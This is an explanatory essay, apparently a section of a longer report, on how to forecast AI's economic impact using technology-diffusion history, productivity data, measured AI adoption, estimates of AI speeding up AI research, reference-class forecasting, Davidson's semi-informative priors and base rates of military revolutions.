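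Computers took less time. Intel sold the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, and US productivity growth picked up in about 1995.

| Technology | Usable form | Wide use in the US | Visible in productivity figures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power in factories | 1881 | About 1920 (half of factory power) | Early 1920s | About 40 years |
| Computers | 1971 | Late 1990s (half of workers) | About 1995 | About 24 years |
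| Generative AI | 2022 | 37% of workers by August 2025 | Not clearly so far | 4 years and counting |

An 1881 prediction that electricity would transform manufacturing would have needed a date of 1912 or later for a jump in 1921 to count as on schedule.

### Adoption lags across countries

Economists often cite electricity and computers because their gains took so long, so the two cases may exaggerate the usual delay. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied a broader sample of 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated that the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, averaged 45 years.

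The lags varied a great deal and have shortened over time. One estimate is that a technology invented ten years after another had a lag about four years shorter. That trend can't continue indefinitely, because the lag would eventually fall below zero. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, instead measured how fast countries with little of a technology catch up with those that have a lot. The gap closed by an average of 4% a year, which halves it in about 17 years. It closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

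A technology can arrive in a country without changing its economy much. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), which covers 25 technologies and 139 countries, therefore models the date of arrival separately from the intensity of use. An earlier version of the paper, Comin and Mestieri (2013), found that poor countries now get new technologies almost as soon as rich ones do, but that the gap in how heavily the two groups eventually use them has grown.

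For AI, the arrival lag is close to zero, because people in most countries could use ChatGPT within months of its release. The historical average of 45 years is therefore a poor forecast for AI's arrival, though intensity of use may still take decades to build up. These studies also share a bias with the lists of famous predictions, because they sample only technologies that spread. They can't show how often promising inventions never spread.

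### The productivity J-curve

A slow start in the statistics can also be partly a measurement error, as *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains. Companies that adopt a general-purpose technology, one with uses in most industries, have to spend heavily on redesigning work, retraining staff and inventing new products. National accounts record most of this spending as a cost and leave out the asset it creates.

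Suppose a company has 100 employees who each make one unit of output a year, and it moves ten of them to redesigning its work around AI. Output falls from 100 to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10%. If those ten had built a machine for the company's own use instead, statisticians would have counted the machine as output. A few years later, all 100 employees are back in production and make 120 units. Measured productivity has risen by a third from its low point, and statisticians attribute the whole rise to greater efficiency, although part of it is the return on an investment they never recorded. On a graph, the dip and later rise look like a J.

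Brynjolfsson and his colleagues applied the correction to computer hardware and software. They estimated that by the end of 2017, US total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) was 15.9% higher than official figures showed.

Flat productivity four years after ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence against a coming transformation. Like the trough in Gartner's hype cycle, it is no stronger as evidence for one. The J-curve helps interpret flat productivity only if someone measures the hidden investment separately, because otherwise it can be used to explain away any disappointing result.

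### What people have measured for AI

In August 2025 the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 37% of US workers used generative AI in their jobs. These workers used it for only part of the day, and the economists estimated that it saved 1.6% of all working hours, which could have raised labour productivity by at most 1.3% since ChatGPT's release.

The share of companies that report using AI is smaller than the share of workers who use it. In autumn 2025, about 10% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. The figure rose to about 17% when the bureau changed the question to ask about use in any business function.

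Gains on single tasks are larger. Fortune (2026) cites a study in which an AI tool raised customer service workers' output per hour by 14% on average. Workers' own estimates are less reliable. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Coding tools have improved a lot since then, but the trial is still a reason to be cautious about any figure based on people's own estimates of time saved.

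*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and a group at MIT, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day. They reported saving almost seven hours a week on average and putting most of that time back into research. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, against about 25% who said it had shrunk, which suggests that AI had made it easier to produce ideas than to test them.

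The computer architect Gene Amdahl worked out the arithmetic of such bottlenecks in the 1960s. If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI does half of a research project ten times faster, the whole project goes 1.8 times faster. Even if AI did that half instantly, the project would go only twice as fast, because the other half, such as growing cells or running a clinical trial, would take as long as before.

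Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found a similar concentration in OpenAI's data. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT, and scientists followed up on about a third of the answers, for example to ask for checks or changes. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. However, all 1,819 scientists in the study had joined a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they were unlikely to be sceptics.

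The bottleneck also helps explain why AI's most dramatic results have been in mathematics. A computer could check a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but a proposed drug has to be tested in patients. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) names validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

Call centres are among the first workplaces where AI may have reduced employment. According to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026), global call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It fell from a year earlier in only the latest eight of Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, and the most recent fall was the steepest. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to move with other office work, but after ChatGPT's release it stalled or fell while other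 office work kept growing. Of the workers who moved on, only 10.8% reached the better-paid technical and customer roles. Half went to other service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

The total decline is real but slow, at about 2% a year. At that rate, the workforce would take more than 30 years to halve, though the decline is speeding up. Revelio's evidence that AI caused the decline is mostly its timing. Some large operators are also cutting costs with AI, and the head of one, TaskUs, has said AI agents could reduce the cost of customer support by 25 to 50%.

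The Philippines, one of the largest outsourcing centres, does not fit the global figures easily. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) puts employment in the country's outsourcing industry at about 1.9 million, and the industry's association reports about 60,000 new jobs in 2025, a rise of roughly 3%. The industry also includes software and back-office work, so call-centre employment could be falling even as the total grows. AI may also help offshore workers compete. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when language is less of an obstacle. In that case, AI would move jobs from rich countries to poorer ones before eliminating them.

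Broader employment data suggest a modest effect. An August 2026 Goldman Sachs report, covered by the Korean outlet Newsway, found that since late 2022 job growth had slowed more in industries more exposed to AI, most clearly in Germany, Australia and the United States. AI was not the only new pressure on those industries, since interest rates also rose sharply in 2022 and software companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

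### The argument that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change the economy over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare it with electricity and the internet, so "normal" can describe a very important technology. They argue that developers can improve AI methods quickly, but people still have to build useful products, individuals have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change their rules and structures. Each of these steps has its own speed limit, which progress in the laboratory doesn't remove.

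The limits on how fast a technology spreads are tightest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer reported good results, but independent researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Hospitals learn from such failures to test new tools before relying on them, which takes time even when the next tool is good. Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute the claim that people took up generative AI faster than earlier technologies. About 40% of US adults used it in 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

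The evidence since then is mixed. The share of working hours spent using AI reached 5.7% by the end of 2025, and revenue has beaten most forecasts. But AI has not reduced the number of radiologists, even though it reads some scans better than most of them, and driverless taxis are still a small part of urban transport. AI's unexpectedly early successes on tests and in mathematics don't count against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which allows for rapid progress in capability.

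The best argument that AI will change the economy faster than electricity did starts from David's explanation of the delay. Factory owners had to replace their buildings to get the full benefit of electric motors, but a company that wants AI can use the computers it already owns, and when a developer improves a model, every customer can have the better version the same day.

AI may also help with its own adoption. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but an AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records, draft new procedures and train staff to follow them. It can also use the same screens as employees, so a company can try it without changing anything first. This makes it quick to start, but it resembles replacing a factory's steam engine with one large electric motor. The large gains would still depend on reorganising the work, which managers, regulators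 and customers have to agree to. If getting their agreement takes up most of the delay, Amdahl's formula applies to adoption too, and the wait would be only a little shorter even if the software were written instantly.

### AI that speeds up its own research

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would be weaker if AI improved so fast that it could soon do most of the work of adoption. The strongest evidence that this is starting comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its previous pace. The evaluators spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). They were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current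 acceleration.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how researchers analyse the tests, and it falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Much of the unredacted evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who is at METR but did not work on the assessment, calculates how much faster methods must improve for the rate of progress to double. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods, which get more out of the same computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its previous rate c, and methods had been improving at a rate a, then methods must improve 2 + c/a times as fast as before. That factor is 3 if the two rates were equal and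 2.5 if methods had been improving twice as fast as computing power. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to get through 4 to 9 times as much work. Cotra raises this to about 10, because good ideas get harder to find as a team uses up the easy ones. Anthropic staff informally estimate 12. If this compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, though Cotra calls that extrapolation naive. If experiments matter more than labour, the same doubling would require a much larger gain from AI, which would make it harder to believe that AI caused most of it.

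Other evidence, however, suggests that AI is not yet speeding up AI research much. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports that, in early results from Epoch AI's new test of research ability, it cannot. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) also found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed an unusually high score for the Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment.

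Weeks later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, or AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. He adds that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that self-improvement ran without people.

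The two statements may be compatible. Four versions of one model family in five weeks show that releases sped up, not necessarily that ability grew faster. And if each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI could be contributing a great deal just to keep overall progress from slowing. The company also had different incentives each time. A safety report that found a large acceleration would have invited stricter controls, while the head of a lab competing for customers gains from describing its progress as self-reinforcing. The October finding deserves more weight because it rests on a measured trend, but it covers the period before three of the four models came out.

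## Which past cases are a fair comparison for AI

There is conflicting evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own research, and weighing it requires detailed knowledge of how AI companies work. Forecasters can also judge a claim that transformation is near by comparing it with past cases, but the answer depends heavily on which cases they choose.

### One claim, several classes

The claim that AI will transform the economy by 2036 can be compared with four kinds of past cases. It is an announced revolution whose promoters gain if people believe it, like the military transformation concepts, whose estimated on-schedule rate ran from 11% to 67%. It is also a technology forecast made ten years ahead, and such forecasts succeeded 38–39% of the time when they had to name roughly the right year. Among recent forecasts about AI itself, expert panels have predicted progress later than it came,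 and company leaders have predicted it earlier. Finally, AI is a general-purpose technology like factory electricity, which took about 40 years to raise productivity.

Any event has countless properties, and each one puts it in a different class with its own frequency. The English logician John Venn pointed this out in 1866, and philosophers call it the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. This advice is hard to apply to AI because narrowing the class makes the cases more similar but leaves fewer of them. The narrowest class, machines that can do nearly all human intellectual work, has no completed case.

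### Why planners need the outside view

In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman joined a team in Israel that was writing a school curriculum on decision-making. The members estimated that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He knew this but had not used it in his own estimate. The team carried on and took eight years.

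In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended starting from the average outcome of similar past cases and adjusting for details of the current case only as far as such details have proved to be good predictors. A forecaster with a convincing story therefore also has to check how often such stories came true.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies very large projects, turned this advice into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster collects finished projects of the same kind, works out how far each one overran, and raises the new budget to match. In a 2002 study of 258 transport projects, Flyvbjerg and two colleagues found that rail projects cost on average 45% more than planned. A railway with a budget of $1 billion should therefore start from an estimate of about $1.45 billion, even if its engineers have good reasons to expect less. They concluded that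 honest optimism could not explain the overruns, and that promoters had understated costs to win approval. Companies that raise money on the promise of AI have a similar incentive to forecast early dates.

The method works for railways because planners have hundreds of finished cases, all measured in money and mostly independent of each other. Claims about AI have no such record. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, makes this point in *Taboo "Outside View"*. Someone had told him that people can only take an outside view of AI rapidly surpassing human ability, because nobody has ever seen it happen. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, since the outside view would work much better if there had been many such events.

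### Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the probability of AGI by the end of 2036. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, for no more money. The estimate is the probability that someone should assign in 2021 if they had been isolated since 1956, when AI research began as a field, and had learned each year only how much effort went into AI and whether anyone had built AGI.

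After 64 years of failure to build AGI, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of success within the next 16. Under the rule, the chance that the next year also fails is 65/66, the chance for the year after that is 66/67, and so on, and the product of these fractions over 16 years is 65/81, or 80%. Davidson rejects the 20% figure because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. With month-long trials, the chance of success within the first ten years would have been 99%.

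His replacement has four settings:

- The start date fixes when to begin counting failures. Davidson mainly uses 1956.
- The trial is the unit of effort that might have produced AGI, such as a calendar year.
- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first trial, before any failures.
- The number of "virtual successes" controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Davidson prefers a value between 0.5 and 1, and a value of 1 keeps the arithmetic simple.

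With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n). The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m / (N + n + m − 1)

Davidson's central case uses N = 300. After 64 years without success, the probability of success in the next 16 years is 16 / (300 + 64 + 16 − 1) = 16/379, or 4.2%. Laplace's rule is the same formula with N = 2.

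Davidson's most important input is the first-trial probability of 1/300, which he bases on reference classes. He lists eleven major achievements of scientific and engineering fields, with a median completion time of 75 years. These suggest a first-trial probability of about 1/50, but he had picked fields that succeeded, so he also made a conservative estimate of 1/300. Well-known mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. Technologies that transformed work and society are so rare that he puts the ceiling for that class at 1/130. He calls all these arguments fairly weak and accepts anything from 1/1000 to 1/100, which changes his forecast from 1.5% to 8.9%.

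The start date makes less difference. Counting from 2000, around when computing power comparable to a brain became affordable, gives 4.8%. Counting from 5000 BC gives 0.2%, but only if an ancient year had the same chance of success as a year today. When Davidson weights each year by its technological progress, the figure returns to about 3%.

#### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is a poor unit if a field is growing quickly, because later years contain more work. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in all the research effort so far. He sets the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for US research since 1930, would get the same answer as before. AI research was growing at about 11% a year, so each year contained about two and a half times as many trials. Measured in years of ordinary research growth, AI's 64 years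 of failure count as about 160, and the next 16 years count as about 40. The formula gives 40 / (300 + 160 + 40 − 1), or 8%. The chance rises by less than two and a half times because the past failures also count for more.

Davidson's last unit is a 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. Using data on how much researchers had improved image-recognition programs, he counts five doublings of computing power as equal to one doubling of research effort, so a tenfold increase in computing power equals about 11 ordinary years. The 64 years to 2020 contained nearly 18 tenfold increases, or about 195 ordinary years. If the largest training run in 2036 costs $100 million, the 16 years from 2020 to 2036 add about 36 ordinary years, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7%. If it costs $100 billion, they add about 69, and the chance is 12 or 13%. Davidson's central figure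 is 15% because he gives substantial weight to a much later start date, on the theory that AGI was impossible until computers could match the brain.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more training compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The table shows his estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036. His overall figure is 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%, and it includes a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible.

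Six years later, the choice of unit matters even more. If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, the calendar-year version will have 70 failures and ten years left, so the chance by 2036 falls to 10/379, or 2.6%. In the computing version, the chance rises instead. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Even at the lower rate, it grows 4,000-fold in six years, more than Davidson's cautious scenario allowed for the full 16 years to 2036. If fourfold growth lasted another ten years, the same formula would give about 11%. That is a big assumption, because someone would have to pay for a further million-fold increase.

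Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) describes the semi-informative priors framework as a sequence of independent trials. When this explanation appeared on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that a "first trial" of AGI has no clear meaning and called the method useless. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because a first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to a 25% chance of success within 100 years of effort, which people can discuss without imagining a first trial.

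Davidson acknowledges more serious weaknesses in his model. It assumes the same underlying chance in every trial and excludes all evidence about how close researchers are. It therefore treats 2026, when AI solved problems that had defeated mathematicians for generations, as a failed year like 1974. The 2026 results also weaken one of his reference classes, since the historical rate of 1 in 170 no longer describes a famous conjecture's chance of being solved. The model is better suited to providing a starting probability than a current forecast. Davidson has since turned to studying causes. In a September 2026 article listed on Forethought's *Tom Davidson* page, he argues that data bottlenecks will slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent one.

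### How often real breaks happen

Another approach is to count the revolutions that did happen, whether or not anyone announced them. *Cavalry to Computer*, Krepinevich's 1994 essay in *The National Interest*, counts as many as ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century. In the first, English longbowmen and Swiss pikemen ended the dominance of heavy cavalry. Later ones came with artillery, sailing ships armed with cannon, new fortresses, muskets, Napoleon's mass armies, railways and rifles, steam-driven steel navies, the tanks and aircraft of the interwar years, and nuclear weapons.

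Ten revolutions in about 650 years is an average of one every 65 years. If they came at random at that rate, the chance of one beginning in any given decade would be about 14%. Five of the ten came after 1790, and the rate since then gives about 22%. According to Modern War Institute's *On the Precipice of a New Era of Warfare*, the historians MacGregor Knox and Williamson Murray recognise only five since about 1618, because they require a change to states and societies as well as armies. Their count gives about 12% per decade.

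These figures are close to the 11–33% that strict scoring gave for announced military revolutions, as we should expect if the announcements carried almost no information. Soviet or American leaders have announced a military revolution in every decade since the 1980s, so an announcement is about as likely in a decade without a revolution as in a decade with one. Its likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and an announcement should barely move our estimate from the base rate of real revolutions.

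Krepinevich also found that real revolutions took from about 15 years, for nuclear missiles and the organisations that operate them, to roughly half a century, for the change from wooden sailing ships to steel battleships. Armies that fell behind usually had access to the new technology but had not reorganised to use it. In 1940 the British and French had about as many tanks as the Germans, of about the same quality, but only the Germans had worked out how to combine them with aircraft and radio.

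AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps across technology. The researchers picked 38 trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, such as the speed of Atlantic crossings and the power of explosives, and measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a measure had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it gained 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. Ten events clearly put a trend more than a century ahead. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump each year, or 1% per decade. The rate for ordinary trends is probably lower, because these 38 were chosen as likely to contain jumps.

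Neither AI trend in the study jumped ahead by even ten years' worth of progress. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, beat its rivals by a wide margin but fell short of a ten-year jump, though this comparison rests on only two earlier years of data. Chess program ratings rose from 1984 to 2018 without a jump that large.

A large jump in performance is neither necessary nor sufficient for a technology to transform its field. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the Great Eastern, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it. It ran at a loss for years and apparently never filled its holds. Germany's Paris Gun, used in the First World War, fired shells 25 miles high, compared with a previous known record of about one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Steady progress can transform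 a field if it is fast enough. Chess programs went from weak to unbeatable without any jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

Grace's explanation of the jump in transatlantic speed is more relevant to AI. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but that did nothing for travel between Europe and America until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The plane that did so in 1919 was about four times as fast as the fastest liners. AI may face similar thresholds in ordinary jobs. A driverless taxi saves the driver's wage only once it is safe enough to run without a driver, so years of improvement can pass with almost no effect on costs. Forecasters who see no effect in those years could then be surprised by a sudden one, even though the technology improved steadily.

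### Do past false alarms count against AI?

People who discount AI claims argue that insiders always have reasons why this time is different. Kahneman's team had such reasons, and so did advocates of the revolution in military affairs, who pointed to the rapid improvement of computers just as AI companies do now. If people give these reasons as often before failures as before successes, hearing them again should not raise anyone's estimate of the chance of success. This argument is sound for reasons that also came up in the failed cases, but it doesn't apply to a reason that came up in none of them.

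The blogger Scott Alexander criticizes a cruder argument on Astral Codex Ten, that people once feared coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, and AI will therefore be safe too. He replies that one false alarm shows only that false alarms exist, which everyone knew, and that people also worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and global warming. To use past panics as a guide, someone would have to show that unfounded fears are more common than neglected dangers, and he doubts that anybody has. A case drawn at random would be weak evidence, but the coffee example is almost no evidence if the person went looking for a false alarm, because they were bound to find one.

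Alexander finds the same flaw in an argument from his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns about advanced AI, often recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one. That example shows only that a confident expert can be wrong. Critics of the coffee story pointed out that kings had feared people would organise revolutions in coffee houses, and that people did.

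Alexander's objection is a good reason not to argue from anecdotes, but it doesn't rule out using a scored list. Fye and colleagues counted successes as well as failures, and Congress's targets for unmanned vehicles went on the list because they had dates, not because they failed. But the military list is not a random sample either, and seven linked concepts are much closer to an anecdote than 258 transport projects are. Alexander was also writing about whether AI is dangerous, not when it will transform anything, and a technology can arrive late and still do harm.

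Kokotajlo complains that people use the term "outside view" to give methods other than reference class forecasting the same prestige. His examples are extending a trend, deferring to a survey, distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction, and adding a few years because projects usually run late. He guesses that only about 20% of uses of the term involve a reference class. He would drop the term and have people name the method they used.

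One reviewer of Kokotajlo's post objected that people misuse "truth" and "capitalism" too, and that the cure is to ask what someone means. Another reader still found the two labels useful for distinguishing arguments based on patterns from arguments based on causes. Neither reply refutes Kokotajlo's main point, that a forecaster who says the outside view makes AGI unlikely should be able to list the cases they are relying on. Kokotajlo also credits the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with observing that a real reference class needs a large sample and a close resemblance, and that anything less is an analogy. By that standard, most comparisons between AI and earlier revolutions are analogies, including the military one.

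The last criticism is that always predicting no change is usually accurate but misses the cases that matter. Someone who had predicted "no military revolution this decade" in every decade since the 1340s would have been right about 55 times out of 65 and missed all ten of Krepinevich's revolutions. Predicting moderate progress for everything on O'Hanlon's list has the same flaw.

The criticism is fair against anyone who treats a low base rate as a definite "no", but it does not make any particular claim more likely. A forecaster who says 14% every decade can expect some revolutions, and so not be surprised by ten of them, without believing every announcement. Acting on every announcement would also be expensive, as the Army found with Future Combat Systems.

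### What AI shares with the military cases

The military record should count less against AI where a cause of the military failures does not apply to AI. Other differences are not a good reason to reject the comparison.

| Feature of AI | The military cases | Reason to leave the class? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can send a new version to every customer at once | Major weapons took more than a decade to acquire | Yes, for deployment |
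| Millions of customers choose to pay for it | One buyer, whose leaders kept replacing the plan | Yes, for deployment |
| Most users have no enemy trying to defeat it | Opponents adapted | Yes, outside war and crime |
| It may speed up its own development | No equivalent | Yes, if the evidence holds up |
| Companies are investing heavily | The Pentagon also spent billions | Weak |
| It works in tests | So did most of the forecast technologies | No |
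| Large gains require reorganisation | The same | No |
| Forecasters profit from early dates | The same | No |

The most important difference between AI and past military concepts is that AI companies earn their revenue from customers, who can stop paying if the product disappoints. A military concept was usually dropped when its sponsor left office, but no single official can cancel AI. Civilian AI also has no enemy working to offset its advantages, as each side does in war, and a company that copies a rival's use of AI spreads the gains through the economy. Military uses of AI do face an enemy, so the military class remains the natural comparison for the Pentagon's current plans.

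Spending on AI is weaker evidence for AI forecasts than its scale suggests. Sarma and colleagues report that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta are investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s expert systems boom, received about $500 million over a decade. The difference shows how seriously investors take the claims, but it does not independently confirm them, because the companies that spend the most also tend to make the boldest forecasts. Sarma and colleagues add that a company may invest because it fears a competitor will get there first. Gray gave much the same reason for the Pentagon's attachment to military revolutions.

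AI's abilities are real, which is the most common argument for excluding it from this class of cases. But guided bombs and drones also had real abilities, and the promised transformation of warfare still did not follow. Like an army with new weapons, a hospital or manufacturer has to change how it works to get the large gains from AI.

The fair comparison depends on whether a forecast is about what AI will be able to do, when it will be widely used, or when it will transform the organisations that use it. For capability, forecasts of information technology and the recent record of AI forecasts are closer matches than military concepts. For widespread use, the differences in the first rows of the table favour AI, and its revenue so far supports this. For transformation, the obstacles that AI shares with the military cases still apply. The main reason to expect a different result is that AI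 might do much of the reorganising itself, which we can't test using any earlier technology.

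## How to adjust a claim that transformation is near

After choosing comparable cases, forecasters have to turn them into a probability and a range of dates. Suppose that in December 2026 the head of an AI company says AI will do most of the work of accountants within two years. This example is invented, but it resembles several claims company leaders have made. Some of the numbers for adjusting it come from records of past forecasts. Others are illustrative, and anyone judging a real claim would have to replace them with their own estimates.

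### Split the claim into three

At the level of capability, the claim means that by December 2028 an AI system will be able to do the tasks that fill more than half of accountants' working hours, at least as well as a typical accountant, in an independent test. At the level of deployment, it means that AI will be doing that share of the work in most accounting firms, while accountants check its work. At the level of transformation, it means that the profession's results will have changed, for example because each accountant serves twice as many clients as in 2026.

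The forecast horizon is two years, so the 30% margin adds just over seven months. Each version is on schedule if it comes true by July 2029.

The share of hours is a better measure than the number of tasks, since a profession can have many small tasks and one that takes up most of the day. It also shows the gap between deployment and transformation. If AI does 60% of the hours but accountants spend a quarter of the saved time checking its work, the hours per client fall by 45%. An accountant could then serve about 1.8 times as many clients, so the transformation claim would narrowly fail even though the deployment claim was true.

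Each of the three probabilities can be no higher than the one before it, because AI can't do most of the work in most firms until a system exists that can, and it can't double the number of clients until firms use it. "Will do" is closest to the deployment claim, so that is the one to estimate first.

### Ask what the announcement adds

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% probability that AI will do most of a given profession's work within two years. The 10% is illustrative, because nobody has counted such cases. Suppose also that company leaders make this claim 80% of the time when it is true and 40% of the time when it is false. The likelihood ratio is 80/40, or 2. By Bayes' rule, a leader's claim changes the odds from 1 to 9 to 2 to 9, which raises the probability from 10% to about 18%.

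If the same person has made the same claim every year, they would probably have made it this year whether or not it was true. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and the probability stays at about 10%. A forecaster who doubled the odds each year would reach 78% after five years without having learned anything. Concluding that the claim must be false because the person has been wrong before is just as wrong, because the 10% estimate never depended on their claim.

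Silence can also be evidence. If leaders make such claims 80% of the time when they are true and 40% of the time when they are false, the likelihood ratio for silence is 20/60, or 1/3, which would lower the 10% probability to about 4%. This only works for people who sometimes stay quiet or change their minds. Sarma and colleagues note that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his own date from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. A forecast from someone who moves their dates later when progress disappoints is better evidence than one from someone who always says two years.

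The same test applies to people who always say that AI is failing. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* checks the claims of a prominent critic of the industry. Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" in a November 2024 talk. Meta's revenue grew 22% in both 2024 and 2025, and in the first half of 2026 it was 30% higher than a year earlier.

A real likelihood ratio is hard to measure from a list of hits and misses. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 of the most prominent public predictions about AI. Five had come due by August 2026, and only one, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. That is a success rate of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If events of this kind would have happened 10% of the time anyway (odds of 1 to 9), the announcements had a likelihood ratio of 2.25. If they would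 have happened 20% of the time, the ratio was 1 and the announcements were not evidence that the events would happen. We can't determine which from the list, because it includes only events that someone announced.

An announcement can also be better evidence about what AI can do than about how it will change other industries. The head of an AI company has seen models that outsiders haven't, but probably knows much less about how accounting firms organise their work. Company leaders can also help make their own forecasts come true. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the whole industry planned around. This is another reason to give more weight to forecasts about things the company controls, such as its next model.

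### Mix the past cases

The 18% depends on an invented prior, so it needs checking against records of real claims. Every case in those records began with an announcement, so the success rates already account for the evidence an announcement provides and go into the mix without further adjustment.

The table combines four estimates of the chance that the deployment claim arrives on schedule, using three sets of weights.

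| Estimate | Chance | Basis | Sceptical weights | Equal weights | Trusting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% prior, updated for the announcement | 18% | Illustrative | 20% | 25% | 10% |
| Dated US military goals | 13% | Measured, 6 cases | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Technology forecasts up to ten years ahead | 38% | Measured, part of a set of about 300 | 15% | 25% | 40% |
| AI company leaders' claims that have come due | 33% | Measured, 4 cases | 15% | 25% | 40% |
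| Weighted average | | | 21% | 26% | 32% |

The weights are illustrative, and changing them moves the result by 11 percentage points. That is less than most arguments about AI timelines would suggest, because a weighted average can't fall outside the range of its inputs. A much higher or lower answer requires adding or removing a class. For example, adding Kott and Perconti's 87% success rate for information technology forecasts, with a weight of one-third, would raise the equal-weights result from 26% to 46%. But those were long-range forecasts of capability, so they are a poor match for a two-year claim about most accounting firms.

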